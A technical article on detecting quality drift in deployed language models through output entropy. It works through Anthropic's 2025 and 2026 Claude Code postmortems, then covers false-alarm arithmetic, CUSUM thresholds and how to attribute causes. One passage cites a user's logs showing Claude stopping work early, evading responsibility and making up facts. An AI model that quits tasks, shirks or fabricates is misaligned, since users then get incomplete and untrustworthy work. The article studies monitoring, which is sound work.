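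The routing error sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. On Bedrock, the share peaked at 0.18%.

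The output corruption came from misconfigured TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A reply to an English question could then contain a Thai greeting, or code could contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler bug was in the step that selects a token. Before selecting one, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, typically enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Finding them requires sorting across several chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed a mismatch in numerical precision, which they believed was the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug in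 the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly, it says, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token may not change a benchmark score. Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

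Ordinary server monitoring would not have helped much either, because the 2025 bugs were "silent" faults. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of faults in the systems that serve language models, uses that term for faults in which the server reports success and passes every health check but the content of the reply is wrong.

### Three product changes in 2026

The changes of spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not Anthropic's API, so a customer who monitored the API directly would not have detected them.

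Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long Claude thinks before it answers, from high to medium because long thinking had made Claude Code seem frozen for some users. Evaluations had already shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits at medium effort, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. Users could switch back to high effort, but most stayed on the default, and many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April and called the change a mistake.

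A bug deleted Claude's reasoning repeatedly. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation history so that it can later see why it made an edit. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once after more than an hour of inactivity. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices.

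The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change to how the program displayed Claude's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

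The brevity instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. During the later investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Drops of this size are easy to miss. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a fall of three points could be chance. (Anthropic does not give the size of the evaluation, and the same drop on two models makes chance less likely.)

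### A fault in a small share of traffic

Of the six causes, the routing error shows most clearly what happens when an operator averages entropy over all traffic. The change in the average is the share of affected responses multiplied by the change in each of them. Suppose that the wrong servers raised the entropy of a response by 0.5 nats, which would be a large effect:

- at a share of 0.8%, the average rises by 0.008 × 0.5 = 0.004 nats
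- at a share of 16%, it rises by 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 nats.

A rise of 0.004 nats is measurable. If the entropy of individual responses has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the average of a million responses has a standard error of only 0.0003. But other things move the average by as much. If replies about programming average 0.3 nats and all others 0.5, the average also rises by 0.004 when the share of programming questions falls by two percentage points, which could easily happen at a weekend. For the same shift to produce a rise of 0.08, the share of programming questions would have to fall by 40 points.

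A monitor of average entropy would probably have missed the routing error for its first three weeks. It might have raised an alarm around 31 August, but complaints had already spiked by then. This assumes that the error raised entropy. It may not have, because a fault can also make a model more confident, and Anthropic does not explain why the wrong servers gave worse answers.

Dividing the traffic into groups reduces the dilution. On the servers meant for long inputs, every short request was there by mistake, so the average over those requests would have shown the full 0.5 nats. But an engineer who thought to separate them would not have needed entropy, because counting the short requests on those servers would have revealed the error. Averaging over each conversation would also have helped with the users who kept returning to the wrong server, although the average for a single conversation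 varies a lot for ordinary reasons.

The output corruption's effect on mean entropy would also have been diluted within each reply. Suppose the healthy probabilities at one position are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. If the fault gives a Thai token a probability of 0.5 and halves the others, entropy at that position rises to 1.09 nats. In a 500-token reply, this raises the mean by only 0.0006 nats, and averaging over uncorrupted replies shrinks the rise further. If the fault instead gives the Thai token a probability of 0.95, entropy falls to 0.24 nats, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on how severe the corruption is.

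A monitor that read the corrupted probabilities would not have detected the Thai token by its surprise either, because a token with a probability of 0.95 has a surprise of only 0.05 nats. A healthy copy of the model scoring the same text might give the token a probability of one in a million, a surprise of 13.8 nats. Anthropic chose a simpler remedy and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Those tests detect only this symptom, but they do so regardless of how much normal text surrounds it.

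### Faults after the point of measurement

With the compiler bug, the model may have computed good probabilities, but the software then chose from them incorrectly. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the bug drops the most likely token, the software draws from the other two with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. A monitor that reads the model's original probabilities still records an entropy of 0.80 nats at that step, even though the most likely token can no longer appear.

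Entropy at later positions may change because the model is continuing from a worse token than usual. A wrong word in the middle of a sentence could raise entropy by spreading probability across more possible next tokens. If Claude recovers quickly, as Anthropic says it often does, any rise would be brief.

The tokens that the software actually drew contain better evidence. In this example their average surprise under the original probabilities is 0.67 × 1.61 + 0.33 × 2.30 = 1.84 nats, compared with 0.80 when the software works. The gap between surprise and entropy, which should average zero at temperature 1, becomes 1.04 nats. This is the same quantity that Ettifouri and colleagues found useless against repetition loops, where the software draws correctly from a distribution that has gone bad. Here the distribution is fine and the drawing is wrong, so the quantity should work. (The provider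 would still need a baseline, because a different temperature or the removal of unlikely tokens also shifts the average a little.)

Experiments with simulated bugs support this. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested ways to check whether a provider runs a model correctly. They altered the selection step so that it picked 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the most likely options, using the top 2 in one version of the bug and the top 32 in the other. Then they scored the text with a trusted copy of the model. Given enough tokens, the average surprise under that copy revealed both versions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

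Karvonen and colleagues' own method repeats the random draw with the same seed and measures how far the provider's token is from the one the trusted copy would have chosen. In its standard form, it detected both versions on the Llama model, but on Qwen it could not distinguish the milder version from harmless differences between types of hardware. They also point out that checking the model's internal states cannot verify token selection, because any text produces matching internal states, however the software chose it. None of their simulated bugs removed the most likely token, so the comparison with Claude's compiler bug is indirect.

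### Changes that move entropy whatever happens to quality

Two of the 2026 changes would probably have triggered an alarm, but the alarm would have been weak evidence that the answers had become worse. Lower reasoning effort reduces the share of reasoning tokens in the output. Suppose that Claude writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at an average of 0.5 nats and a 500-token answer at 0.2 nats. The mean is 0.44 nats. If the reasoning shrinks to 800 tokens and nothing else changes, the mean falls to 0.38 nats and the sum of the token entropies falls from 1,100 to 500 nats. Both measures would fall in the same way on tasks where the extra reasoning had not improved the answer. The entropy of the answer tokens might rise at the same time because less reasoning precedes them, but a monitor that pools all tokens could miss that rise.

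The brevity instruction would have changed entropy even more directly. If removing predictable filler shortens a reply from 400 tokens averaging 0.2 nats each to 130 tokens averaging 0.3 nats, the sum falls from 80 to 39 nats while the mean rises by half. Monitors of the sum and the mean would both raise alarms, one for a fall and the other for a rise, whether the shorter replies were better or worse.

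Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the day it introduced the instruction. A new model needs a new baseline, and one collected after that date would have included the instruction's effect. Only traffic to the older models could have shown the effect of the instruction alone.

Deleting the reasoning could have raised or lowered entropy. Without its reasons for an earlier edit, a model may spread probability over more possible next steps, which raises entropy. Repetition lowers it, and the two effects could partly cancel across many sessions. The bug also affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so averaging over all traffic would have diluted its effect. Comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones would have avoided that dilution. The billing data held a more direct clue, because the deletions kept the software from reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this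 is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

### How overlapping faults looked like one decline

On 27 August 2025, a Sonnet 4 user could get a bad answer because of the routing error or the corruption, an Opus 4.1 user because of the corruption, and a Haiku 3.5 user because of the compiler bug. Many other users had no problem. Anthropic writes that the reports looked like "random, inconsistent degradation" and did not point to any one cause. In 2026, the lower effort and the deleted reasoning overlapped for almost two weeks, and the brevity instruction followed six days after Anthropic fixed the deletion. Pooling such reports, or entropy, combines the faults into one series that no single change can explain.

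Examples from users helped to separate these causes. Thai characters in an English reply suggest a fault in token generation rather than a slightly weaker model. After Anthropic found the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and rolled the change back there too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice from 9 September, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The April postmortem also credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. This seems to be common outside Anthropic as well. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an analysis of eight weeks of failures in one AI agent system, found that thousands of tests had prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and that the best detector was a person reading the output.

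Anthropic partly identified one cause early from its deployment records. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) includes a copy of a notice from late August 2025, in which Anthropic said that a change to its serving software had made Opus 4.1's answers worse from 25 to 28 August. Anthropic said it had rolled back the change for that model. The dates match the output corruption, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. But a deployment record helps only if someone thinks the change could matter. When complaints rose on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because it seemed routine.

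The strongest evidence for the compiler bug came from reproducing it. Engineers reduced it to a short program that returned correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 and rolled the change back there only as a precaution, so it is uncertain whether the bug affected that model. For the brevity instruction, they measured the effect of each line in the system prompt by removing lines one at a time and comparing evaluation results.

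*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar variety of causes in 70 resolved errors from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models. The most common symptom was lower benchmark accuracy, but the causes were spread fairly evenly across the serving program, the implementation of the model, the low-level code for the chips and numerical rounding. One error cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found it.

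### A user's drift analysis

Users of Claude Code also measured drift. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 sessions from the user's own logs. Claude wrote the analysis, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the post to Stella Laurenzo. The analysis measured Claude's behaviour instead of entropy. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited in early February, but only 2.0 by mid-March. A script that caught Claude trying to stop too early or avoid responsibility was triggered 173 times in 17 days, and never before 8 March.

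The fall in reading is large, but the script's count is weaker evidence because the user wrote the script in response to the behaviour it counts. The analysis attributed the decline to shorter thinking. It estimated that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February, and argued that a change in March then hid this from users by hiding the reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. But he named two other changes that would have affected how long Claude thought. These were the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think and became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February.

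The causes in the postmortem do not fully explain the data. The ratio of reading to editing had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort, although InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the postmortem's causes. Adaptive thinking could account for part of that early drop. The user also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March.

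A provider can establish much more from its own records, as another user's complaint shows. Cherny read five of that user's transcripts and checked the settings of each request. All had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had made up facts in turns with no reasoning, while the turns with long reasoning were correct, so he suspected that adaptive thinking sometimes allowed too little reasoning. The user switched it off and still reported poor results. The postmortem two weeks later does not list adaptive thinking as a cause, so its three causes may not account for every complaint.

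## Why false alarms are common and how to calculate their rate

Entropy varies even when nothing is wrong, so an entropy monitor will sometimes raise false alarms. The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare the fault is, how often the monitor tests for it and how the alarm rule combines evidence. Noisy entropy estimates and outdated baselines also cause false alarms. An operator can estimate most of these effects before switching the monitor on.

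### Rare attacks

Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless prompts. (These figures are illustrative and do not describe a published system.) If π is the prevalence of attacks, d the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 prompts.

| Prevalence | Attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
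|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 4.2% | 420 | 336 | 958 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The middle row uses the 4.2% prevalence from the test in which Alshaalan and Rodrigues combined CPD Online with LLaMA Guard. They chose it to resemble logs of real use, where they put the share of toxic and unsafe inputs at 3% to 10%. Machine-optimised attacks are only some of those inputs, so the prevalence that matters for CPD Online is probably lower.

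People often overlook prevalence when they judge a test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the calculation to computer security. He assumed a small installation that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson also believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

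When attacks are rare, reducing false positives helps much more than catching more attacks. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 10%, catching every attack instead of 80% would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.08% while still catching 80% of attacks would raise precision to 50%. The absence of an alarm also adds little information, since 99.98% of unflagged prompts are harmless, compared with 99.9% of all prompts.

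### Many tests

A small false positive rate also produces many alarms if the monitor tests often. Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 endpoints every hour. If nothing had changed, a 1% significance level would produce 189 × 24 × 0.01, or about 45, false alarms a day. Their endpoints ran for a combined 42.8 years, so the same level would have produced about 3,700 false alarms. That is about 100 for each of the 37 suspected changes that their 12-standard-deviation rule flagged.

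These alarms would come in clusters. Each test compares two windows of 24 requests, and an hour later the windows still contain mostly the same requests, so one odd day can trigger several alarms in a row. Clustering reduces the number of separate incidents to investigate but not the average number of alarms.

Repeated testing soon produces a false alarm, even on a single stream. If hourly tests at the 1% level were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 21% in a day and 82% in a week. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if an operator repeats it indefinitely.

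*Who Drifted* measured this effect on streams of scores from a language model acting as judge. A test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. On streams that did change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second, so these apparent successes were also false alarms.

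### Slack and correlation in a CUSUM

A CUSUM avoids treating each value as a separate test, but its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the slack k and the threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of steps before a false alarm:

(exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

The formula assumes independent, normally distributed values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a CUSUM that detects only rises. With h = 5, the average time to a false alarm is 938 steps for k = 0.5 and 142 steps for k = 0.25. As k approaches 0, the formula approaches b², which is 38 steps. The textbook figure of 465 given earlier is lower than 938 because it is for a CUSUM that detects both rises and falls, which raises false alarms about twice as often.

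Raising h can compensate for the missing slack, but it slows detection. With k = 0, h must be about 29.5 to match the 938 steps, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 30 steps on average instead of 10.

The average of 38 steps does not apply to Alshaalan and Rodrigues' detector, which also has k = 0, because its total restarts with every prompt. They also tried k = −0.5, which adds half a standard deviation to the total at every token, and F1 improved on all six models. However, a negative k makes the total grow with length even on normal text, so any difference in length between attacks and benign prompts would matter even more.

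Positive correlation between neighbouring values shortens the average time to a false alarm. Independent deviations tend to cancel because a high value is as likely to be followed by a low one as by another high one. But if a difficult passage keeps entropy high for ten tokens, the CUSUM adds up ten deviations that all have the same cause. In an example from Bourazas, the settings would produce a false alarm every 200 steps on average if values were independent. That average falls to 38 steps when half of each deviation carries over to the next value, and rises to 743 when deviations tend to reverse.

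The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. If the prediction model is correct, the errors are independent and the formula applies again. But the predictions also adjust to a lasting shift, so only part of it appears in the errors. In the example where half of each deviation carries over to the next value, a shift of one standard deviation in the original values becomes a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, detection takes about 28 steps, compared with 10 for independent values.

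### An alert that fires on sampling noise

All these calculations assume that the monitor measures entropy accurately. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) proposes an alert based on rough estimates, meant to detect "value drift", a gradual departure from the behaviour that a model's developers intended. The algorithm works as follows.

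1. Sample 50 responses to each new prompt.
2. Use a classifier to put each response into one of five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, or off-topic.
3. Calculate the entropy of the category shares, which Fadli calls ethical entropy.
4. If it differs from the previous prompt's entropy by more than 0.001 nats, raise an alert and retrain the model.

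The algorithm also declares a threshold of 0.2 nats and a window of 100 interactions, but it uses neither.

A limit of 0.001 nats is far too small for 50 responses. If the counts are 30, 5, 5, 5 and 5, moving one response from the largest category to another changes entropy by 0.034 nats. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the algorithm would raise an alert at nearly every step without any change in the model. Fadli reports an average entropy of 0.12 nats for instruction-tuned models, which could mean that 97.4% of responses fall into one category and the rest into another. Even with a model this predictable, chance differences between samples would raise an alert at about 73% of steps. The true entropy may also change from one prompt to the next, because successive prompts are different questions.

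Using the declared threshold of 0.2 nats would help, but not enough. The variance of an entropy estimate from n responses is approximately

(Σ p (log p)² − H²) / n.

For shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance of the entropy estimate is 0.77/50, so its standard deviation is 0.124 nats. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.176 nats. The second estimate would therefore exceed the first by more than 0.2 nats about 13% of the time by chance. Because the algorithm responds to falls as well as rises, about 25% of comparisons would raise a false alert. Reducing that to 1% would take about 256 responses per prompt.

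Averaging over the declared window would be more effective. If the algorithm compared the average of 100 prompts with the average of the previous 100, sampling noise in the difference would fall from 0.176 to 0.018 nats. Sampling noise alone would then almost never trigger a false alert at a limit of 0.2 nats, but a sudden change could take up to 100 prompts to show its full effect.

An alert with fewer false alarms could still miss value drift. In Fadli's conversational example, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 nats per interaction. This is below the alert limit of 0.001, so a monitor that measured the rate accurately would not have raised an alert. A model that switched from answering every question helpfully to giving only misaligned answers would have zero entropy before and after the switch. The evidence for drift is also weak, because Fadli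 simulated the interactions and assumed a constant rate of entropy production for the less-aligned models.

### Bias from small samples

Averaging reduces random error but not the tendency of small samples to underestimate entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that, for K possible outcomes and N samples, the average shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats when N is large. For Fadli's five categories, the shortfall is about 0.04 nats with 50 responses and 0.10 with 20. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) shows in simulations that the shortfall grows with the number of possible outcomes, so it matters more for free-text answers than for five categories.

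To save money, Fadli suggests sampling only 20 to 50 responses for low-risk interactions and more when the monitor flags possible drift. Increasing the sample from 20 to 100 would raise the average estimate by about 0.08 nats even if the model had not changed, so checking a flag with a larger sample would tend to confirm it even when there is no drift.

If K is known, adding (K − 1)/(2N) to the estimate removes most of the bias but leaves the random error unchanged. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, and that reducing bias may increase variance.

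Other measures of drift are noisy in small samples too. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods with the population stability index, which adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, and found frequent false alarms below about 200 samples. In a separate calculation with ten categories, a very large baseline and the common limit of 0.1, the index exceeds the limit by chance about 35% of the time with 100 samples but only 2% with 200.

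### Baselines that move

More samples do not reduce false alarms when normal behaviour changes. Suppose that programming makes up 60% of traffic during the day and 30% at night. With the same illustrative figures as for Claude's routing error (0.3 nats for replies about programming and 0.5 for all others), average entropy is 0.38 nats by day and 0.44 by night. With 10,000 replies an hour and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats between replies, an hourly average has a standard error of 0.003 nats. The average for every hour of the night would therefore be about 20 standard errors above a daytime baseline.

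Pooling day and night into one baseline gives an average of 0.41 nats and a standard deviation of about 0.03 between hours. A rule with a limit of three standard deviations no longer raises an alarm at night, but a daytime fault must now raise entropy by 0.12 nats to trigger it, compared with 0.009 under a daytime baseline. The pooled baseline would not prevent false alarms from a CUSUM. With k = 0.5, twelve hours at one standard deviation above the average bring the total to about 6, so a threshold of 5 would cause a false alarm every night.

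New users can shift the average permanently. If a new customer's questions average 0.7 nats and make up 5% of traffic, the overall average rises by about 0.015 nats, or five standard errors.

Planned releases also make a baseline obsolete. If a company updates its model or system prompt every two weeks, the old baseline could cause 26 expected but unhelpful alarms a year. Collecting a new baseline takes at least a week if traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, so the monitor would lack a complete baseline at least half the time.

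### The cost of stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. The table uses Siegmund's formula with k = 0.5. The last three columns give the average number of steps needed to detect a lasting rise, with the size of the rise measured in standard deviations.

| h | Steps to a false alarm | Delay, rise of 1 | Delay, rise of 0.5 | Delay, rise of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 38 | 142 |
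| 6 | 2,573 | 12 | 51 | 251 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16 | 84 | 738 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 20 | 125 | 2,074 |

Raising the threshold h from 5 to 10 would reduce false alarms across 189 hourly streams from one every five hours to about one a month. The average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation would double, from 10 to 20 hours. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that, for a CUSUM designed for the change that occurs, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. But for a rise of only 0.25 standard deviations, which is smaller than k, the delay would increase from six days to twelve weeks.

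An operator running repeated significance tests can divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that this substantially reduced false alarms but often made detectors less sensitive. Allowing one false alarm a month across 189 hourly streams would require a significance level of about 0.0007%. Chauvin and colleagues' permutation test with ten requests per period cannot give a p-value below 0.0011%, so it would never raise an alarm at that level. For a normally distributed test statistic, keeping an 80% chance of detecting the same change would take about 2.4 times as many requests at the 0.0007% level as at the 1% level.

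### Calibration and sequential tests

Formulas are unreliable for correlated data, so operators can choose the threshold by running the monitor on recorded normal streams. They should keep the values in their original order, because shuffling would remove the correlation. *What Changed?* (2026) set each detector's sensitivity so that it raised no alarms on simulated normal streams, then tested the detectors on different streams. If the same streams were used for both steps, the threshold could fit their chance features and appear more reliable than it is.

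Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of normal data. If false alarms occur independently, an operator needs about three years of data without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one a year. Thirty-six similar streams can supply that much data in a month, but not if a shared event such as a holiday affects them all. Calibrating a detector to limit false alarms can also make it miss small faults. In *Who Drifted*, a calibrated Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to the CUSUM, kept its intended false-alarm rate but missed a subtle increase in the judge's leniency.

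Ville's inequality limits the probability that a sequential test such as the bets on image classifiers will ever raise a false alarm, even on an endless stream. With a limit of 5% per stream, an average of at most about nine out of 189 unchanged streams would ever raise one. Limiting the probability of any false alarm across all 189 streams to 5% would mean raising the stake required for an alarm from 20 to 3,780. In the earlier example, where each image multiplied the stake by 1.4, the alarm would then come after 25 images instead of nine.

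The additional delay varies. In *What Changed?*, a betting test raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes, but the experiments used only ten random seeds. Farran's sequential monitor, which checks whether a model's predicted probabilities match outcomes, detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives, but it was much slower when a change affected only some inputs.

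The guarantee also fails if the data violate the test's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran another type of sequential detector on evidence from real forecasts, and the detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor raises alarms on clean data, testing the deployed software over its full intended running time, and checking for dependence between values.

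### Seasonal baselines

An operator can avoid the nightly false alarms by keeping a separate baseline for each hour of the week, but this divides the data into 168 groups. After four weeks, each group contains only four values, too few to estimate normal variation well. If both the average and the standard deviation come from those four values, a limit of three standard deviations gives about 13 false alarms a week instead of the expected 0.5. Estimating a single standard deviation from all hours together reduces this to about 1.2, provided that the hours vary by similar amounts.

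Seasonal baselines can also make a recurring fault look normal. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might switch to lighter models when traffic is heavy. If that happened every weekday afternoon while the operator collected the baseline, the lighter model's outputs would count as normal for that time. Updating the baseline after an alarm carries a similar risk. The monitor in *What Changed?* replaces its reference data with data from after the change. This prevents repeated alarms, but if nobody investigates the first one, the fault becomes part of the new baseline.

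### A second check before action

Repeating a test on new data removes many of the false alarms caused by chance. If Chauvin and colleagues' endpoints had to fail two independent tests at the 1% level to raise an alarm, the 45 false alarms a day would fall to about one every two days. Alarms would come a day later, because the second test needs another 24 hourly requests. Requiring both tests to fail would also miss more real changes. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting a change, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Repetition would not help with a moving baseline, because the new customer's questions would still be in the data the next day.

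Checking flagged prompts with a second, different kind of detector can reduce false alarms. Suppose the second detector catches 90% of the attacks among the prompts flagged by the first and flags 5% of the harmless ones. At a prevalence of 4.2%, precision rises from 26% to 86%, but at 0.1% it rises only from 0.8% to 13%. The two detectors together catch 72% of attacks, compared with 80% for the first alone. These figures assume that the detectors make independent mistakes. If both tend to flag harmless prompts in an uncommon language, precision will improve less.

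Whether an uncertain alarm is worth acting on depends on the action. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using alerts to start a more thorough investigation, while Fadli's algorithm retrains the model immediately. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* describes a forecasting system in which the automatic response to alarms did harm, and the benefit came from a separate, more robust way of updating the model. For the illustrative attack detector at 4.2% prevalence, blocking every flagged prompt makes sense only if stopping an attack does at least 2.9 times as much good as blocking a harmless user does harm. At 0.1% prevalence, that ratio must be at least about 125.

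## Why one drift signal fits many causes, and what narrows them down

Even a correct alarm shows only that the outputs have changed. Outputs depend both on what users send and on the system that answers:

P(output) = Σ P(input) × P(output | input)

The probability of an output is the sum of P(input) × P(output | input) over all possible inputs. P(input) describes the traffic, while P(output | input) depends on the model, its settings and the serving software. A change in any of these can change the distribution of outputs.

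### Different causes, same average

Average entropy also weights each type of prompt by its share of traffic. In the table's baseline, 80% of prompts are easy, with an entropy of 0.2 nats, and 20% are hard, with an entropy of 1.2 nats.

| Situation | Share of hard prompts | Entropy, easy prompts | Entropy, hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Harder traffic | 40% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
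| Model update | 20% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Temperature change with the same effect | 20% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Harder traffic and a more confident model | 40% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

If s is the share of hard prompts and d is a rise in entropy on every prompt, the average entropy is 0.2 + s + d. An average of 0.60 therefore fits any combination in which s and d add up to 0.4, such as 30% hard prompts and a rise of 0.1. Collecting more data makes the average more precise but leaves all these combinations possible.

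Averaging entropy separately for easy and hard prompts distinguishes harder traffic from a model update only if the mix of prompts within each group stays the same. For example, if half of the hard prompts have an entropy of 0.9 nats and half have 1.5, their average is 1.2. If the share with 1.5 nats grows to two thirds, the average rises to 1.3 even though the model has not changed.

Separate averages do not distinguish the update from the temperature change, and sometimes no measurement of the outputs could. For example, a model at temperature 2 gives exactly the same probabilities as a model with logits half as large at temperature 1. Most updates, however, do not scale all logits equally. Temperature scales the log-odds between any two next tokens by the same factor, so it never changes which token is most likely. If a different token becomes most likely after the same text, temperature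 cannot be the only cause. Checking this requires individual token probabilities, not just their entropy.

In the last row of the table, two changes cancel and the average stays at 0.40 nats, so a monitor of average entropy raises no alarm. The fall from 1.2 to 0.7 nats on hard prompts could mean that the new model answers them correctly more often, or that it now repeats one wrong answer to each.

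### Dividing a change between causes

When traffic and model change together, it may be unclear how much of the drift each one caused. Suppose hard prompts grow from 20% to 40% of traffic and their entropy rises from 1.2 to 1.7 nats, while easy prompts stay at 0.2. The average then doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. If the traffic changes first, it adds 0.20 and the model adds another 0.20. If the model changes first, it adds only 0.10 and the traffic adds 0.30, because the rise in entropy on hard prompts increases the average more when there are more of them.

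*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for changes in a model's performance. Its method calculates how much performance would change if only some of the underlying distributions changed, then divides the total change among them using Shapley values. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a contributor's average effect over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. In the example above, the Shapley values are 0.25 nats for the traffic and 0.15 for the model.

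Zhang and colleagues reweight existing data to estimate the effect of changing one distribution alone. In this example, each easy prompt in the baseline would get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each hard prompt a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weighted average of the old entropies is then 0.60 nats, which is what harder traffic alone would produce. This only works if the baseline contains prompts similar to the new ones, so it would fail if users started writing in a language that the baseline lacks.

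The method can also attribute a change only to distributions that an engineer has listed. If the list contains just "traffic" and "model", the method attributes the effect of a temperature change to the model. And because it explains changes in performance, it needs the correct answers for both periods.

### Harmless drift

Finding the cause of drift does not show whether it did any harm, because the distribution of outputs does not contain the correct answers.

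Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran one of the first broad comparisons of drift detectors for image classifiers. The best detector compared the classifier's output probabilities for each class on old and new images, and corrected for the number of classes tested. Across ten kinds of simulated change, it detected 47% of cases with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. Testing the raw pixels instead detected 36% and 72%.

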